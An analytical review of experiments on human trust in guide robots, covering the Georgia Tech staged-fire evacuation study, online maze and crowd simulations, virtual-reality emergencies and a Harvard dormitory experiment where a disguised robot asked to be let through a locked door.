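The participants came from Georgia Tech, the Atlanta university where the researchers worked, and received $10 each. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told them they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test on it. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, but did not mention an emergency. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which carried a sign, not yet lit, that read "Emergency Guide Robot".

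In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot drove straight to the conference room for 13 participants. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article behind the conference room's closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with smoke, which set off an alarm.

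When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit with red LEDs and pointing with its white arms. They reached it before they could reach any exit they knew. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs. They are unlikely to have misread the gesture. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) summarises earlier tests of several designs, in which people found a robot with two arms the easiest to understand.

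The result contradicted the researchers' prediction that people would not follow a robot that had guided them badly. Nobody faced the smoke without a robot, so the experiment did not directly measure what people would have done on their own. However, Wagner points out in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides on the project, that evacuees tend to leave through the door they came in by. If all 26 people headed for an unfamiliar back exit, the robot was very probably the cause.

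### From 26 participants to 42

After everyone had followed the robot, the researchers looked for a failure bad enough to stop people from following it. They tested another 16 participants in three small groups.

| Group | People | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 13 | The robot went straight to the conference room |
| Circuitous | 13 | The robot went into the wrong room and circled before reaching the right one |
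| Broken robot | 5 | A researcher announced that the robot had broken down |
| Immobilised robot | 5 | The robot stopped and stayed where it was |
| Incorrect guidance | 6 | During the alarm, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit |

The group sizes come from Wagner's slides, except that of the broken-robot group, which is the number left over from the total of 42.

Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 (69%) in the three extra groups did.

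The robot pointed six people towards a dark room that was partly or wholly blocked by furniture and did not look like a way out. Robinette and colleagues report that most of them did not go back the way they had come, so at most two did. At least one of the three people who used the marked exit must therefore have belonged to the broken or immobilised group. Together with the figures above, this means that at least two of the six went where the robot pointed.

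A later column in Communications of the ACM, two of whose authors had worked on the experiment, reports that 95% of participants "either followed the robot's guidance or stood by the robot". This figure covers all five groups, so it doesn't contradict the 26 out of 26 in the main experiment. Wagner and colleagues count 13 of 13 participants when the robot had not failed before the alarm and 27 of 29 when it had, or 40 of 42 in total. Robinette counts 39 of 42, or 93%, and neither account explains the difference of one person. Georgia Tech's press release mentions only the total of 42 and quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot, which is true only of the main experiment.

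Counting people who stood by the robot as followers also makes the result look slightly stronger than it was. Someone who waits next to a robot in a smoky hallway has not accepted its directions, although failing to leave by the known exit could be fatal in a real fire. If those who waited are not counted as followers, the share who followed the robot is 37 of 42, or 88%.

### What participants said about their choice

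According to the column in Communications of the ACM, most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot either because they thought it had better information than they did or because they believed that nobody would, or could, program it to mislead people. The first reason is understandable because participants had seen little of the building. An emergency robot might have a map of the exits and information about where the fire was, although this one had just had trouble finding a conference room.

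The second reason is odder, because nothing the robot did suggested that it had been programmed to lead people into danger. Half of the main group had seen it get lost, and a robot that gets lost can lead people into a fire without being programmed to. If participants really believed that the programmers' good intentions ruled out a wrong turn, they underestimated the chance of failure, which is overtrust on the risk definition. This is the most direct evidence of overtrust in the experiment, but it consists of explanations that people gave afterwards.

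Participants' explanations of their own behavior can be unreliable. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% indicated that following it meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from the fact that they had followed the robot. Their answers therefore can't independently confirm what their behavior suggested.

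The sign may have contributed too. It was on the robot from the start but lit up only in the emergency, when the robot also started using its arms, so participants could have thought the robot had switched to the job it was built for. The researchers were concerned that people still believed in the robot's "stated purpose" after seeing it make mistakes in a related task. But every participant saw the same sign, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made.

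### Trust in the people behind the robot

Participants had come to a university for a study of how well a robot guides people, and the researchers had asked them to follow the robot. When the same robot pointed down a smoky hallway, some of them may have just carried on with the task. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers themselves suggested participants might have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

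Participants may also have reasoned that a university would not let its robot lead visitors into danger. The belief that nobody would program the robot to mislead people is about its makers. On this view, participants trusted the researchers and were right to, because the researchers had taken care that nobody would be harmed.

The broken-robot group partly tests whether people followed the robot only because the researchers had vouched for it. In this group, a member of the research staff apologised, said that the robot was "broken again" and gave directions to the room instead. Some participants still followed the robot when the alarm went off, even though the researchers had withdrawn their endorsement of it as a guide, which counts against that explanation. But when the robot reappeared a few minutes later with its lights on, participants may have thought that somebody had repaired it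 or that the next part of the study had begun. Participants may also have still been trying to do what the study required, which would fit with the behaviour of the two people who waited beside the robot for instructions.

The online maze experiments offer a better argument against the objection. Many people in them abandoned a robot after a single failure, although they too knew that researchers had supplied it. Researchers' authority evidently doesn't make people follow a faulty robot in every setting, but it might when the researcher has greeted them in person and is somewhere in the building. Testing this would require a comparison that the 2016 experiment lacks, such as a human guide who had also got lost, or a plain arrow on a stand. If people followed the arrow just as readily, the result would have little to do with robots.

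The researchers favored the explanation that the robot itself had become an "authority figure", which people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment did not vary the robot's authority or the time pressure.

### Doubts about the fire

There is good evidence that many participants did not believe the fire was real, and those who did not had little reason to think carefully about the way out. Wagner's slides report low scores on a scale of realism and a noticeable change on a scale of confusion. Some participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

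Wagner and colleagues reply that participants followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic. This reply is weaker than it sounds because everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so no answer could have distinguished those who followed from those who didn't. The reply shows that some people who found the emergency realistic followed the robot, but it doesn't show that they would have done so in a real fire.

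The doubt also affects whether the behaviour counts as overtrust. Someone who is sure the smoke comes from a machine and follows the robot out of curiosity has judged the risk correctly.

### Whether the earlier mistake mattered

Participants may have noticed that the robot got lost but thought this had no bearing on its ability to find an exit. Wagner and colleagues answer that most participants reported recognising the robot's earlier mistake and still chose to follow it. That rules out their having missed the mistake, but they may still have thought it irrelevant.

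The robot's earlier failure seems relevant because finding a conference room and finding an exit both require a robot to locate itself in the building. On the other hand, the robot in the circuitous group did eventually reach the right room. Its followers had seen it waste their time, but not strand them or lead them into danger. They could reasonably have concluded that it was slow but would eventually reach the destination.

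The results of the extra groups fit this explanation quite well. The researchers wrote that the only way they found to convince people not to follow the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. People seem to have given little weight to a fault in the previous task and more to one in the current task. With the dark room, however, at least two people disregarded even an error during the emergency. The irrelevance of the earlier error doesn't explain their behavior, because the bad advice was in front of them.

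### Whether participants saw another way out

Wagner and colleagues use an account of trust in which a person who trusts must recognise an alternative. Their survey suggests that many participants did not notice the exit sign and focused almost entirely on the robot. Participants had just come in through the marked doorway, so they knew of another way out, but they may not have thought of it in the hallway. Wagner and colleagues concede that in this case the situation may not meet their conditions for trust.

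They suggest that adrenaline makes people in an emergency focus on the most obvious route, and they cite earlier research in which people became passive in emergencies and accepted most instructions. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the doubts about the fire, because someone who thinks the smoke is part of the experiment has little reason to feel a rush of adrenaline. Both explanations could be true of different people, but the more participants felt safe, the fewer could have had their attention narrowed by fear.

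A robot with lights and moving arms that stands between a person and the exit they already know could also hold their attention even if the person felt no fear. A large flashing sign there might have the same effect.

Wagner and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it was "open to debate" whether trust was involved in these decisions at all. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) wrote that the earlier work had "definitely demonstrated" a tendency to overtrust evacuation robots. The more cautious statement fits the data better. The 2022 paper describes an experiment that could help answer the question. Before a virtual fire or shooting, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them choose one and lead the way out of a building. It later makes two obvious navigation errors, and in the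 emergency it leads them away from clearly marked exits. Eye tracking records whether they notice the signs, so a researcher could separate the people who saw another way out and rejected it from those who never saw it.

### Whether following was a mistake

Even a participant who believed in the fire may have been right to follow the robot to the back exit. The exit existed, and the smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, so they could reasonably suspect that the familiar route led towards the fire. One of the main purposes of an evacuation robot is also to send people to exits they would not have chosen, because a crowd that heads for the entrance can block it. Wagner's slides mention the Station nightclub fire of 2003, in which 100 people died, as an example of this danger.

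If a failure on either route would be equally bad, a participant who thought there was a 30% chance that smoke had made the familiar route impassable should follow a robot they expected to fail one time in five. The researchers did not ask for such estimates, and participants could hardly have worked them out in a hallway with an alarm sounding. So the main experiment shows that people gave the robot's earlier failure little or no weight, but it does not show that they took the more dangerous route.

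The dark room is a much better example of overtrust. The robot offered people a route with no visible exit instead of the doorway they had already used, and its earlier failure gave them another reason to refuse. But the evidence is weakest for this condition because it comes from only six people.

### Small groups and the limits of a staged emergency

The main experiment is small, but large enough to rule out a big effect. If seeing the robot fail made half of people refuse to follow it, all 13 people in the circuitous group would follow it in only about one in 8,000 repetitions of the experiment (0.5¹³). If it made one person in ten refuse, all 13 would still follow about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The experiment therefore conflicts with the large drop in following seen in the online mazes, but is compatible with a modest one. The groups of five provide much weaker evidence.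 Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had broken down, a group of five would contain no refusals about a third of the time.

Most of the 42 volunteers were college students, and the researchers acknowledged that young students might trust technology more readily than other people. All of the volunteers met the same robot in the same building, and they reached it before they reached an exit they knew. Each of these features could have made them more likely to follow the robot, and the experiment did not vary any of them.

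A more frightening emergency would answer some of the objections, but Wagner's review explains why researchers are limited in how much they can frighten participants. People who believe they are in danger make decisions differently, so the data are of doubtful value if the staged emergency convinces nobody, but participants who are convinced could panic and hurt themselves. An ethics board has to approve the procedure, and participants know throughout that they are in an experiment. At a university, people also start to hear that the fire is staged, so researchers need to finish within a few days and nights if possible.

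More convincing smoke would not completely remove the doubt about realism. As long as participants know that researchers must keep them safe, a sensible participant will think the danger smaller than in a real fire. Wagner still argues for checking simulations with physical experiments, and reports that his group's attempts to confirm its simulation results this way had "mixed results".

### Other evacuations with physical robots

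A very different figure comes from *Robot Guided Crowd Evacuation* (Boukas and colleagues, 2015), which used a model of crowd movement to plan a robot's guidance and then tested the robot on people in a simulated evacuation. According to Wagner's review, the robot improved evacuation times and led about 12% of the evacuees to follow its guidance. In 2021 Wagner knew of no other evacuation experiment, outside his own group's, that had tested a physical robot with human participants.

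The 12% and 100% figures measure different things. Each Georgia Tech participant met the robot alone and had already spent time following it. In a crowd, people can follow each other, and many may never come close enough to a robot to take directions from it. The 12% is a share of the evacuees, not necessarily the share who would follow the robot's directions if it addressed them personally. The result is not necessarily disappointing, since Wagner cites earlier simulation work in which guiding a small percentage of evacuees greatly improved survival. Still, it is a reason not to treat the 2016 result as a general law that people obey robots in emergencies. Whether other people are present, and what they do, may matter more than how the robot performed earlier.

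As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the 2016 experiment with a physical robot that fails before the alarm. The closest work is a series of experiments at Penn State, where Wagner had moved. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people, alone or in groups, and report in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* that 95.28% followed a robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so the calculation probably leaves six people out.

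A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure for one condition. Each participant received $50 and knew that the study involved a robot, but not that there would be an emergency. A remotely operated robot with two arms led the participant to a room to read. Four minutes after the participant sat down, an experimenter set off smoke alarms, and the robot offered to lead the way to the farther of two marked exits. Twelve of the 14 people in this condition followed it.

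These experiments answer some of the objections to the earlier one, because they took place in another building and their 14 participants were 20 to 65 years old, with an average age of 28.5. They strengthen the evidence that a lone person will usually follow a robot away from a familiar exit. But this robot had made no mistakes on the way to the room, so participants had not seen it fail. The central finding of 2016, that an earlier failure made no visible difference, still depends on the 29 people at Georgia Tech who saw one.

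Designers have drawn opposite lessons from this work. Wagner's review recommends that an evacuation robot act as an authority figure so that people comply, but only if its developer has shown that it will do no harm. That condition is essential because people would also follow a broken robot if it acted with authority. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) instead cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason to build robots that stay out of evacuees' way and do not try to guide them.

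## Virtual emergencies and the effect of a robot's mistake

In the staged fire, all 13 people who had watched the robot take a roundabout route still followed it. When the same researchers simulated an emergency on a computer screen, only half of the people whose robot had failed chose it again (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). The two experiments presented the decision in very different ways, which probably explains much of the difference in results, though it is less clear what explains the rest.

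### Two rounds in a maze

Participants took part on their own computers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They moved through a three-dimensional office building, laid out like a maze, and had to find its only exit. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot then behaved in one of three ways:

- An efficient robot led the way straight to the exit, which took about 30 seconds.
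- A circuitous robot explored many routes and found the exit after about 90 seconds.
- An incorrect robot went directly to a corner with no exit and stopped there.

The second round took place in a different maze. The robot performed as it had in the first round, but participants did not know in advance that it would.

The two experiments differed mainly in what was at stake. In one, participants could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. Participants in the other were asked to act as they would in a real emergency, and they "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Robinette and colleagues recruited people until 30 had chosen each kind of robot in the first round. The second-round figures therefore leave out everyone who turned the robot down in the first.

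| | Money bonus | Survival deadline |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot in round 1 | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Chose an efficient robot again in round 2 | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Chose a circuitous or incorrect robot again | 42 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Said they trusted that robot in round 2 | 24 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Chose that robot again without saying they trusted it | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
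| Correlation of stated trust and use in round 2 (φ) | 0.422 | 0.745 |

(For the survival experiment, the article's summary of comments lists 31 people who chose the failed robot again, but its other statistics fit 30.)

After poor guidance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments, from about nine in ten to about four in ten. In the bonus experiment, where only money was at stake, the share who used the robot was 13 points lower after a failure than after efficient guidance, a difference that could be chance. In the emergency, it was 47 points lower. It made little difference whether the robot had been slow or had never reached the exit, although the researchers had expected never reaching the exit to do more damage.

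The survival deadline did not make people trust the failed robot much less. In the bonus experiment, 22 people trusted the robot and chose it again, compared with 21 in the emergency. Another 20 people in the bonus experiment chose it again without trusting it, compared with 9 in the emergency, so higher stakes seem to have made people act on their distrust. The comparison is imperfect because the emergency robot also had arms and a sign, and because more people had refused it in the first round. Many of those who refused said they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine, so the people who remained may have been more favourable to robots.

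The φ in the table measures how closely two yes-or-no answers agree, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. A value of 0.745 means that in the emergency most people who used the robot said they trusted it, and most who refused it said they did not. This supports treating use as a measure of trust, but only for this experiment, since use matched reported trust much less closely with a bonus. People also reported their trust after the round, so some may have inferred it from their choice, as participants in the staged fire seem to have done.

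### Why people went back to a failed robot

Comments that participants wrote during the bonus experiment suggest that most of those who used a robot they distrusted did so out of curiosity. Of the 20 people who chose the failed robot without trusting it, 12 were curious and only two thought it did better than they would alone. Seven others also thought it did better, but they had said that they trusted the robot. In their 2018 article, Wagner and colleagues give a different explanation, that people used a robot they distrusted because they considered it better than no guidance.

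Curiosity was also the most common reason in the emergency, where 13 people mentioned it. Someone who follows a robot out of curiosity, knowing that a death in the game has no real consequences, has not misjudged a risk. Overtrust is a more likely explanation for the eight people who thought the robot did better than they could alone and the six who expected it to improve in the second round.

Whether those people were mistaken depends on their chances without the robot. According to the instructions, about half of people survived without one, so the robot was worth choosing only if it had a better than even chance of getting them out in time. Suppose a participant initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After one failure, that person should expect the robot to succeed one time in three, which makes it the worse choice. A participant who started with more faith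 in emergency robots could still have put its chances above one half. The true chance was zero, but participants could not have known that from a single round.

### Failures that people did not recognise

People can only give up on a failed robot if they notice that it has failed. In pilot studies, Robinette and colleagues tried four other kinds of failure and dropped them because participants took too long to realise that anything was wrong. One robot got close to the exit and then kept running into a wall, but participants did not understand that it was stuck. Another searched the whole building except where the exit was, then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes, ten times as long as the circuitous robot needed to find the exit.

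The researchers do not report how many people did this, or what they stood to lose. The behaviour is understandable, though, because a searching robot always looks as if it might be about to succeed, and each new corridor adds only slightly to a follower's reasons to give up. The followers did underestimate the chance that the robot had failed, as the risk definition of overtrust requires, and 15 minutes could be fatal in a real fire.

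After the pilot, the researchers kept the two failures that participants could recognise, so the finding that half of people gave up applies only to obvious failures. A real robot that is lost may look more like the one that people followed for 15 minutes.

### Robots against crowds

A later online experiment resembles the staged fire much more closely than the mazes do. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019), a robot guided 480 people to a meeting room in a simulated office. For half of them, it detoured in a figure of eight around an office on the way. In the room, participants answered a question about the robot's performance, and then an emergency began with a 40-second countdown. The robot directed them towards an exit on the right, which they could not yet see, without anyone asking whether they wanted a guide.

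Nayyar and Wagner also varied two features of the emergency. In half of the groups, human figures ran left, towards an exit that was equally far away and also out of sight. The robot either led the way (shepherding) or stood still and pointed to another robot further along the route (a handoff). Each of the eight groups had about 60 people.

| Share who followed the robot | Robot leads, no mistake | Robot leads after a mistake | Robots point, no mistake | Robots point after a mistake |
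|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% | 27% | 19% |
| Crowd runs the other way | 45% | 12% | 2% | 3% |

When the robots only pointed and a crowd ran the other way, almost nine in ten people followed the crowd. They didn't necessarily distrust the robots. In an unfamiliar building, several people running in one direction are evidence that an exit is there, and they may know the building better than a robot that has just gone in circles. But following them could be a mistake if the crowd blocks the exit.

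The robot's earlier mistake seems to have mattered more when there was a crowd to follow. It reduced the share of participants who followed the robot by 33 percentage points with a crowd and by 15 without one. The smaller drop could be due to chance in groups of this size, and so could the difference between the two drops. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that people who doubt a robot leave it more readily when they can see somewhere else to go. Participants in the staged fire had nobody else to follow.

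These percentages are based on where people ended up, so they miss changes of mind. Wagner notes that some people appear to have started towards the robot's exit before turning to follow the crowd, and that people's movements often conflict with what they say they did.

### Why the mazes and the staged fire disagree

Robinette and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the virtual or the physical setting produced behaviour closer to that in a real emergency. The settings differ in at least five ways that could matter. In the mazes, people had to make an explicit choice beforehand, and the robot had failed at the task it was about to repeat. In the staged fire, the robot was physically present, people may have been more aroused, and an experimenter was on site.

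An explicit choice shows people the alternative and gives them a moment to remember what happened last time, whereas many participants in the staged fire seem to have looked only at the robot. The second difference affects how relevant the robot's earlier failure is. A robot that has just failed to find one exit probably can't be relied on to find the next, but a detour on the way to a meeting room is weaker evidence that it can't find an exit.

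Nayyar and Wagner's experiment removed both features but still took place on a screen. The effect of the mistake was 15 points, compared with 47 in the mazes, so the two features together probably account for a large part of the maze result. The comparison can't show how much each contributed. The mistakes also differed in their consequences, since the detour to the meeting room did participants no harm, whereas those who followed the failed robot in the maze died in the simulation. A cleaner test would keep the maze and its failures, and have the robot wait at the start of the second round without asking anyone to choose.

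Even without an explicit choice, however, only 60% of participants in the virtual emergency followed the robot that had made a mistake. If the true rate in a real building were also 60%, all 13 people in the staged fire would have followed the robot in only about one of every 770 repetitions (0.6¹³). The countdown may explain part of this gap, because the researchers counted anyone who had not reached the robot's corridor after 40 seconds as not having followed it.

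The evidence is mixed on whether physical presence explains the difference. People had complied more often with odd requests from a robot in the room than from one on a screen, but presence had no detectable effect in the simulated drone strikes. People can also follow a virtual robot as uniformly as a physical one. In an early simulation that Robinette and colleagues described in 2013, all 15 volunteers followed the robot in their first scenario, although some noticed that it was passing nearer exits. The researchers considered that simulation simple and not very stressful.

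Arousal could explain the gap if fear narrows people's attention to the robot. The maze results don't support this, since fewer people chose the robot when survival was at stake than when money was. But a countdown in a game is unlikely to frighten anyone much, so the mazes are a poor test of the effect of fear. The staged fire is also a poor test, because many participants doubted that they were in danger.

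The experimenter's presence may matter more than either. A volunteer in a laboratory may feel obliged to follow the robot so as not to disappoint the experimenter, whereas someone at home has nobody to disappoint. An experimenter can also make people feel safe, which would make following the robot seem less risky. None of these experiments varied whether an experimenter was present. Researchers could test this cheaply by running the same simulation in people's homes and in a laboratory.

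### What carries over from a screen to a room

Simulations predict quite well whether people will understand a robot. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (2016), Robinette, Wagner and Howard showed people robots that signalled them to go left, go forward, turn around or stay where they were. One group of 64 watched videos of virtual robots, another 64 watched videos of real ones, and 48 people stood in front of the real robots. The robots signalled with their own movements, a screen with text and arrows, a pair of arms, or arms and a screen together.

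People understood about 41% of the instructions from a robot that only moved its body, both in simulation and in person, and 33% when they saw the real robot on video. They understood the robot with arms and a screen equally well in all three settings. The only large difference was for the robot with arms but no screen, with people understanding 83% of its instructions in simulation, 80% on video and about 56% in person.

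About two-thirds of that drop came from the signal to turn around. The people in the room were standing with their backs to a wall, so they concluded that the robot meant something else. The smaller differences on the other three signals could be due to chance. Robinette and colleagues call the discrepancy an anomaly of their test location, which is fair as a judgment of the robot. But it also shows a risk of simulations. People use their surroundings to interpret a robot's signals, so leaving out a wall or a familiar door can change what they think the signals mean.

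The experiment did not test whether people would obey the robots. The researchers expected people to be more likely to follow instructions from a physical robot, and they limited their conclusion to studies of understanding. The group that saw the robots in person was about nine years younger than the group that watched the real robots on video, and 46 of its 48 members were students. The two groups still gave similar answers. Age and occupation therefore seem to matter little for understanding a robot's gestures, though they could still affect whether people follow the robot.

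*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in both settings. Twenty-eight people protected two computer servers from "hackers" with the help of two patrol robots, which sent an alert when they detected an intruder. Half did this on a university campus and half in an on-screen replica of it. Trust scores and performance did not differ significantly between the settings, though with 14 people in each group, only a large difference was likely to show.

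People's behaviour and comments differed more between the two settings than their trust scores did. On campus, they mostly stayed in a room with video feeds, preferred to see intruders for themselves, and compared the robots to pagers and security cameras. In the simulation, they patrolled, relied on the alerts and spoke of the robots as assistants. The researchers who analysed the interviews knew which setting each person had been in, which may have exaggerated the contrast. If the contrast is real, two groups can give a robot the same trust score and still rely on it differently, so equal scores are not enough to validate a simulation. People also checked the physically present robots more, although they would be expected to check them less if presence alone made people defer.

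Dallas and colleagues also review earlier comparisons. One found no significant difference in trust between virtual reality, a screen and the real world. In another, people at first behaved less trustingly towards a virtual robot than a real one, but the gap closed as they gained experience. Evacuees usually have no time to gain experience, so the initial gap may matter most in emergencies.

### Fires and attackers in virtual reality

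Virtual reality could combine the control of a simulation with some of the fear of a staged emergency. Wagner, Holbrook and their colleagues have built a system in which participants wear a headset, sit in a swivel chair and walk by sliding their feet. A physical robot greets them in the laboratory, and a virtual copy of it then gives them a tour of university buildings. As in the design they described in 2022, the robot makes two obvious errors before the emergency and tells participants they may use any exit.

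In the fire scenario that Wagner and colleagues describe, bystanders collapse while the robot leads the participant through the smoke. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario with an active attacker. The participant hears gunshots, sees a bystander die, and is near a window when it shatters. The robot first recommends hiding. Later it tries to lead the participant to a distant exit near the attacker, away from closer exits that other people have already escaped through.

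For one group, the robot announces that it is powering down and gives no advice. This shows what people do without a robot's guidance, which the staged fire could not show. Participants also get time to explore freely before the emergency, so they are less likely to follow the robot because they misunderstood the rules. They could still follow it because they feel that doing so is polite or expected.

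The system records several kinds of data:

| What researchers record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether, how far and how long people follow; the distance they keep | Compliance, and changes of mind along the way |
| Gaze | Whether people saw the exit signs, and how long they looked at the robot |
| Head movements | How actively people searched for information |
| Pupil size and grip strength | Arousal |

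These measures could help separate explanations that the staged fire could not. If fear narrows attention, people with wider pupils and a firmer grip should look at fewer exit signs and follow the robot more. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers have to allow for smoke and flashes. In 2023 the group was adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that simulated injuries would hurt and participants would have a real reason to avoid them.

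The group has described the design in much more detail than the findings. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues reported that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments, but gave no figures. An undated profile of Holbrook's laboratory, UC Merced's *How I AI*, adds that robots led people past clearly marked exits, and that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. In one study, more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. The profile gives no sample sizes, and as of late 2026 the group does not appear to have published how often participants followed the robots.

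Those rates matter because people often delay evacuating even without a robot. Wagner notes that many people do nothing when an alarm sounds, and that some were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. If half of the people whose robot had powered down also stayed where they were, the robot's advice would explain little about why the others stayed.

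Hiding on a robot's advice is not always overtrust either. Wagner writes that people must shelter in place during a gun attack, and he wants robots to guide them in doing so. Holbrook and colleagues nonetheless include following the advice to hide in their measure of overtrust, because there are exits nearby. The robot's last recommendation is a clearer test, since it leads people towards the attacker and away from exits that others have used safely.

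The finding about humanoid robots is also hard to reconcile with the simulated drone strikes, where the same laboratory found that humanlike form made little difference. The suggested explanation there, that people want a robot to suit its job, might account for both results if leading people to safety seems a more human task than recognising images. Without the figures, it isn't possible to tell how large the difference was, or whether the two robots also differed in size, voice or speed.

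Robots have different jobs in other recent virtual studies. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) concerns robots that intervene against an attacker. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, 56 people escaped down a simulated hotel corridor shared with four robots. They most liked robots that pulled aside to let them pass, and least liked robots that drove down the middle to reach the exit quickly. No one had to decide whether to follow a robot, so the results provide little evidence about overtrust, but they suggest people will welcome a robot that does not try to lead them.

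## A field experiment with a robot at a locked door

Unlike participants in the fire and maze studies, who had agreed to take part, people in the dormitory experiment of Booth and colleagues met the robot on their way home and did not know they were being studied. The robot asked them to let it through a locked door, and their response depended heavily on whether they were alone and what the robot seemed to be doing. The experiment shows that a robot can get into a secured building by asking. It is weaker evidence that people trust robots too much, because most people who were alone ignored the plain robot, and human intruders can be even more successful at getting in.

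### At the dormitory door

On eleven evenings in March 2016, between 7 p.m. and midnight, the researchers placed a small wheeled robot at the entrance to one of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator steered it and chose its lines from a short script. When someone approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" and added a "please" if they walked on. It could answer questions only by saying "yes", "no" or its name (Gaia), or by repeating its request. The door closed too fast for the robot to follow anyone in, so to let it in, someone had to hold the door or press the wheelchair-access button.

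Piggybacking means entering a secured area behind an authorised person, with that person's consent. The residents had been told to watch for it. Every door had a sign discouraging it, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. Harvard had also received several bomb threats in the previous four years.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, a plain robot outside the door asked to come in. In the second, the same robot was inside and asked to go out. In the third, the robot outside posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a start-up that the researchers had invented and given a website. It carried cookies from a late-night bakery that students knew, and said it was making a delivery. The researchers interviewed people afterwards, and ran after some who had avoided the door because of the robot. The 72 trials involved 108 people, 47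 alone and the rest in 25 groups of two to five.

| Trials in which people helped the robot | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Cookie robot asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

### Which differences were significant

Two differences were statistically significant. In the researchers' regression models, the disguise multiplied the odds of entry by 6.7 (p = 0.001), and being in a group multiplied the odds of helping by 3.3 (p = 0.024). The undergraduate thesis behind Booth and colleagues' article compares the conditions directly. People who were alone admitted the disguised robot more often than the plain one (p = 0.0008), and groups admitted the plain robot more often than people alone did (p = 0.0086).

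The evidence for the effect of the disguise is stronger than the evidence for the effect of being in a group, because the researchers assigned the robot's version at random but could not assign people to groups. Residents who came home with friends may have differed from those who came home alone in other ways, such as the time of night they arrived.

The difference between leaving and entering was not significant (p = 0.181), and Booth and colleagues conclude that people were as likely to help the robot out as in. With 10 people in one condition and 16 in the other, the sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the true rates were 40% and 19%, a study would need about 70 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison was meant to show whether people thought about security, since a robot leaving seems less of a threat than one entering,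 but it does not settle that question.

The six people who did not help the robot leave can't have been afraid of letting an intruder in, so ignoring the robot is not necessarily a sign of caution. Some of the 13 people who left the plain robot outside probably had no interest in it either. Booth and colleagues report that participants "saw no harm in leaving it".

### Apparent legitimacy

The disguise gave the robot apparent legitimacy, meaning that it made the robot seem entitled to do what it was doing. Many people who met the plain robot at the entrance called the situation "weird" and said they could not work out the robot's purpose. When it carried cookies, almost everyone thought it was delivering them, and nobody mentioned an unclear purpose as a reason for their decision. Booth and colleagues suggest that people who were alone ignored the plain robot because helping it seemed pointless,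 and would have ignored it even if it had posed no threat.

Other studies suggest that legitimacy matters. Booth and colleagues note that several people in the staged fire gave the robot's illuminated sign as a reason for following it. In the survey by Weerawardhana and colleagues, more people were willing to hand over an identity document when a specialist had deployed the robot.

However, the disguise changed several things at once. It added a logo, a stated reason and a familiar brand, which could all make the robot seem safer. It also suggested that someone inside was waiting for cookies, so a resident might have held the door as a favour to that person, without thinking the robot any safer than a plain one. Testing a robot that stated a reason but carried no food would help separate these two motives.

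People had good reason to believe the disguise, since a robot with a box of cookies outside a dormitory at ten in the evening is probably delivering them. But the disguise was easy to produce, and an attacker could do the same. If 999 of every 1,000 robots that look like couriers really are couriers, residents are right to think the next one is almost certainly harmless, but by reasoning this way they will also let in the one impostor. Appearance helps people tell a courier from a robot with no obvious reason to be there, but not from a good imitation.

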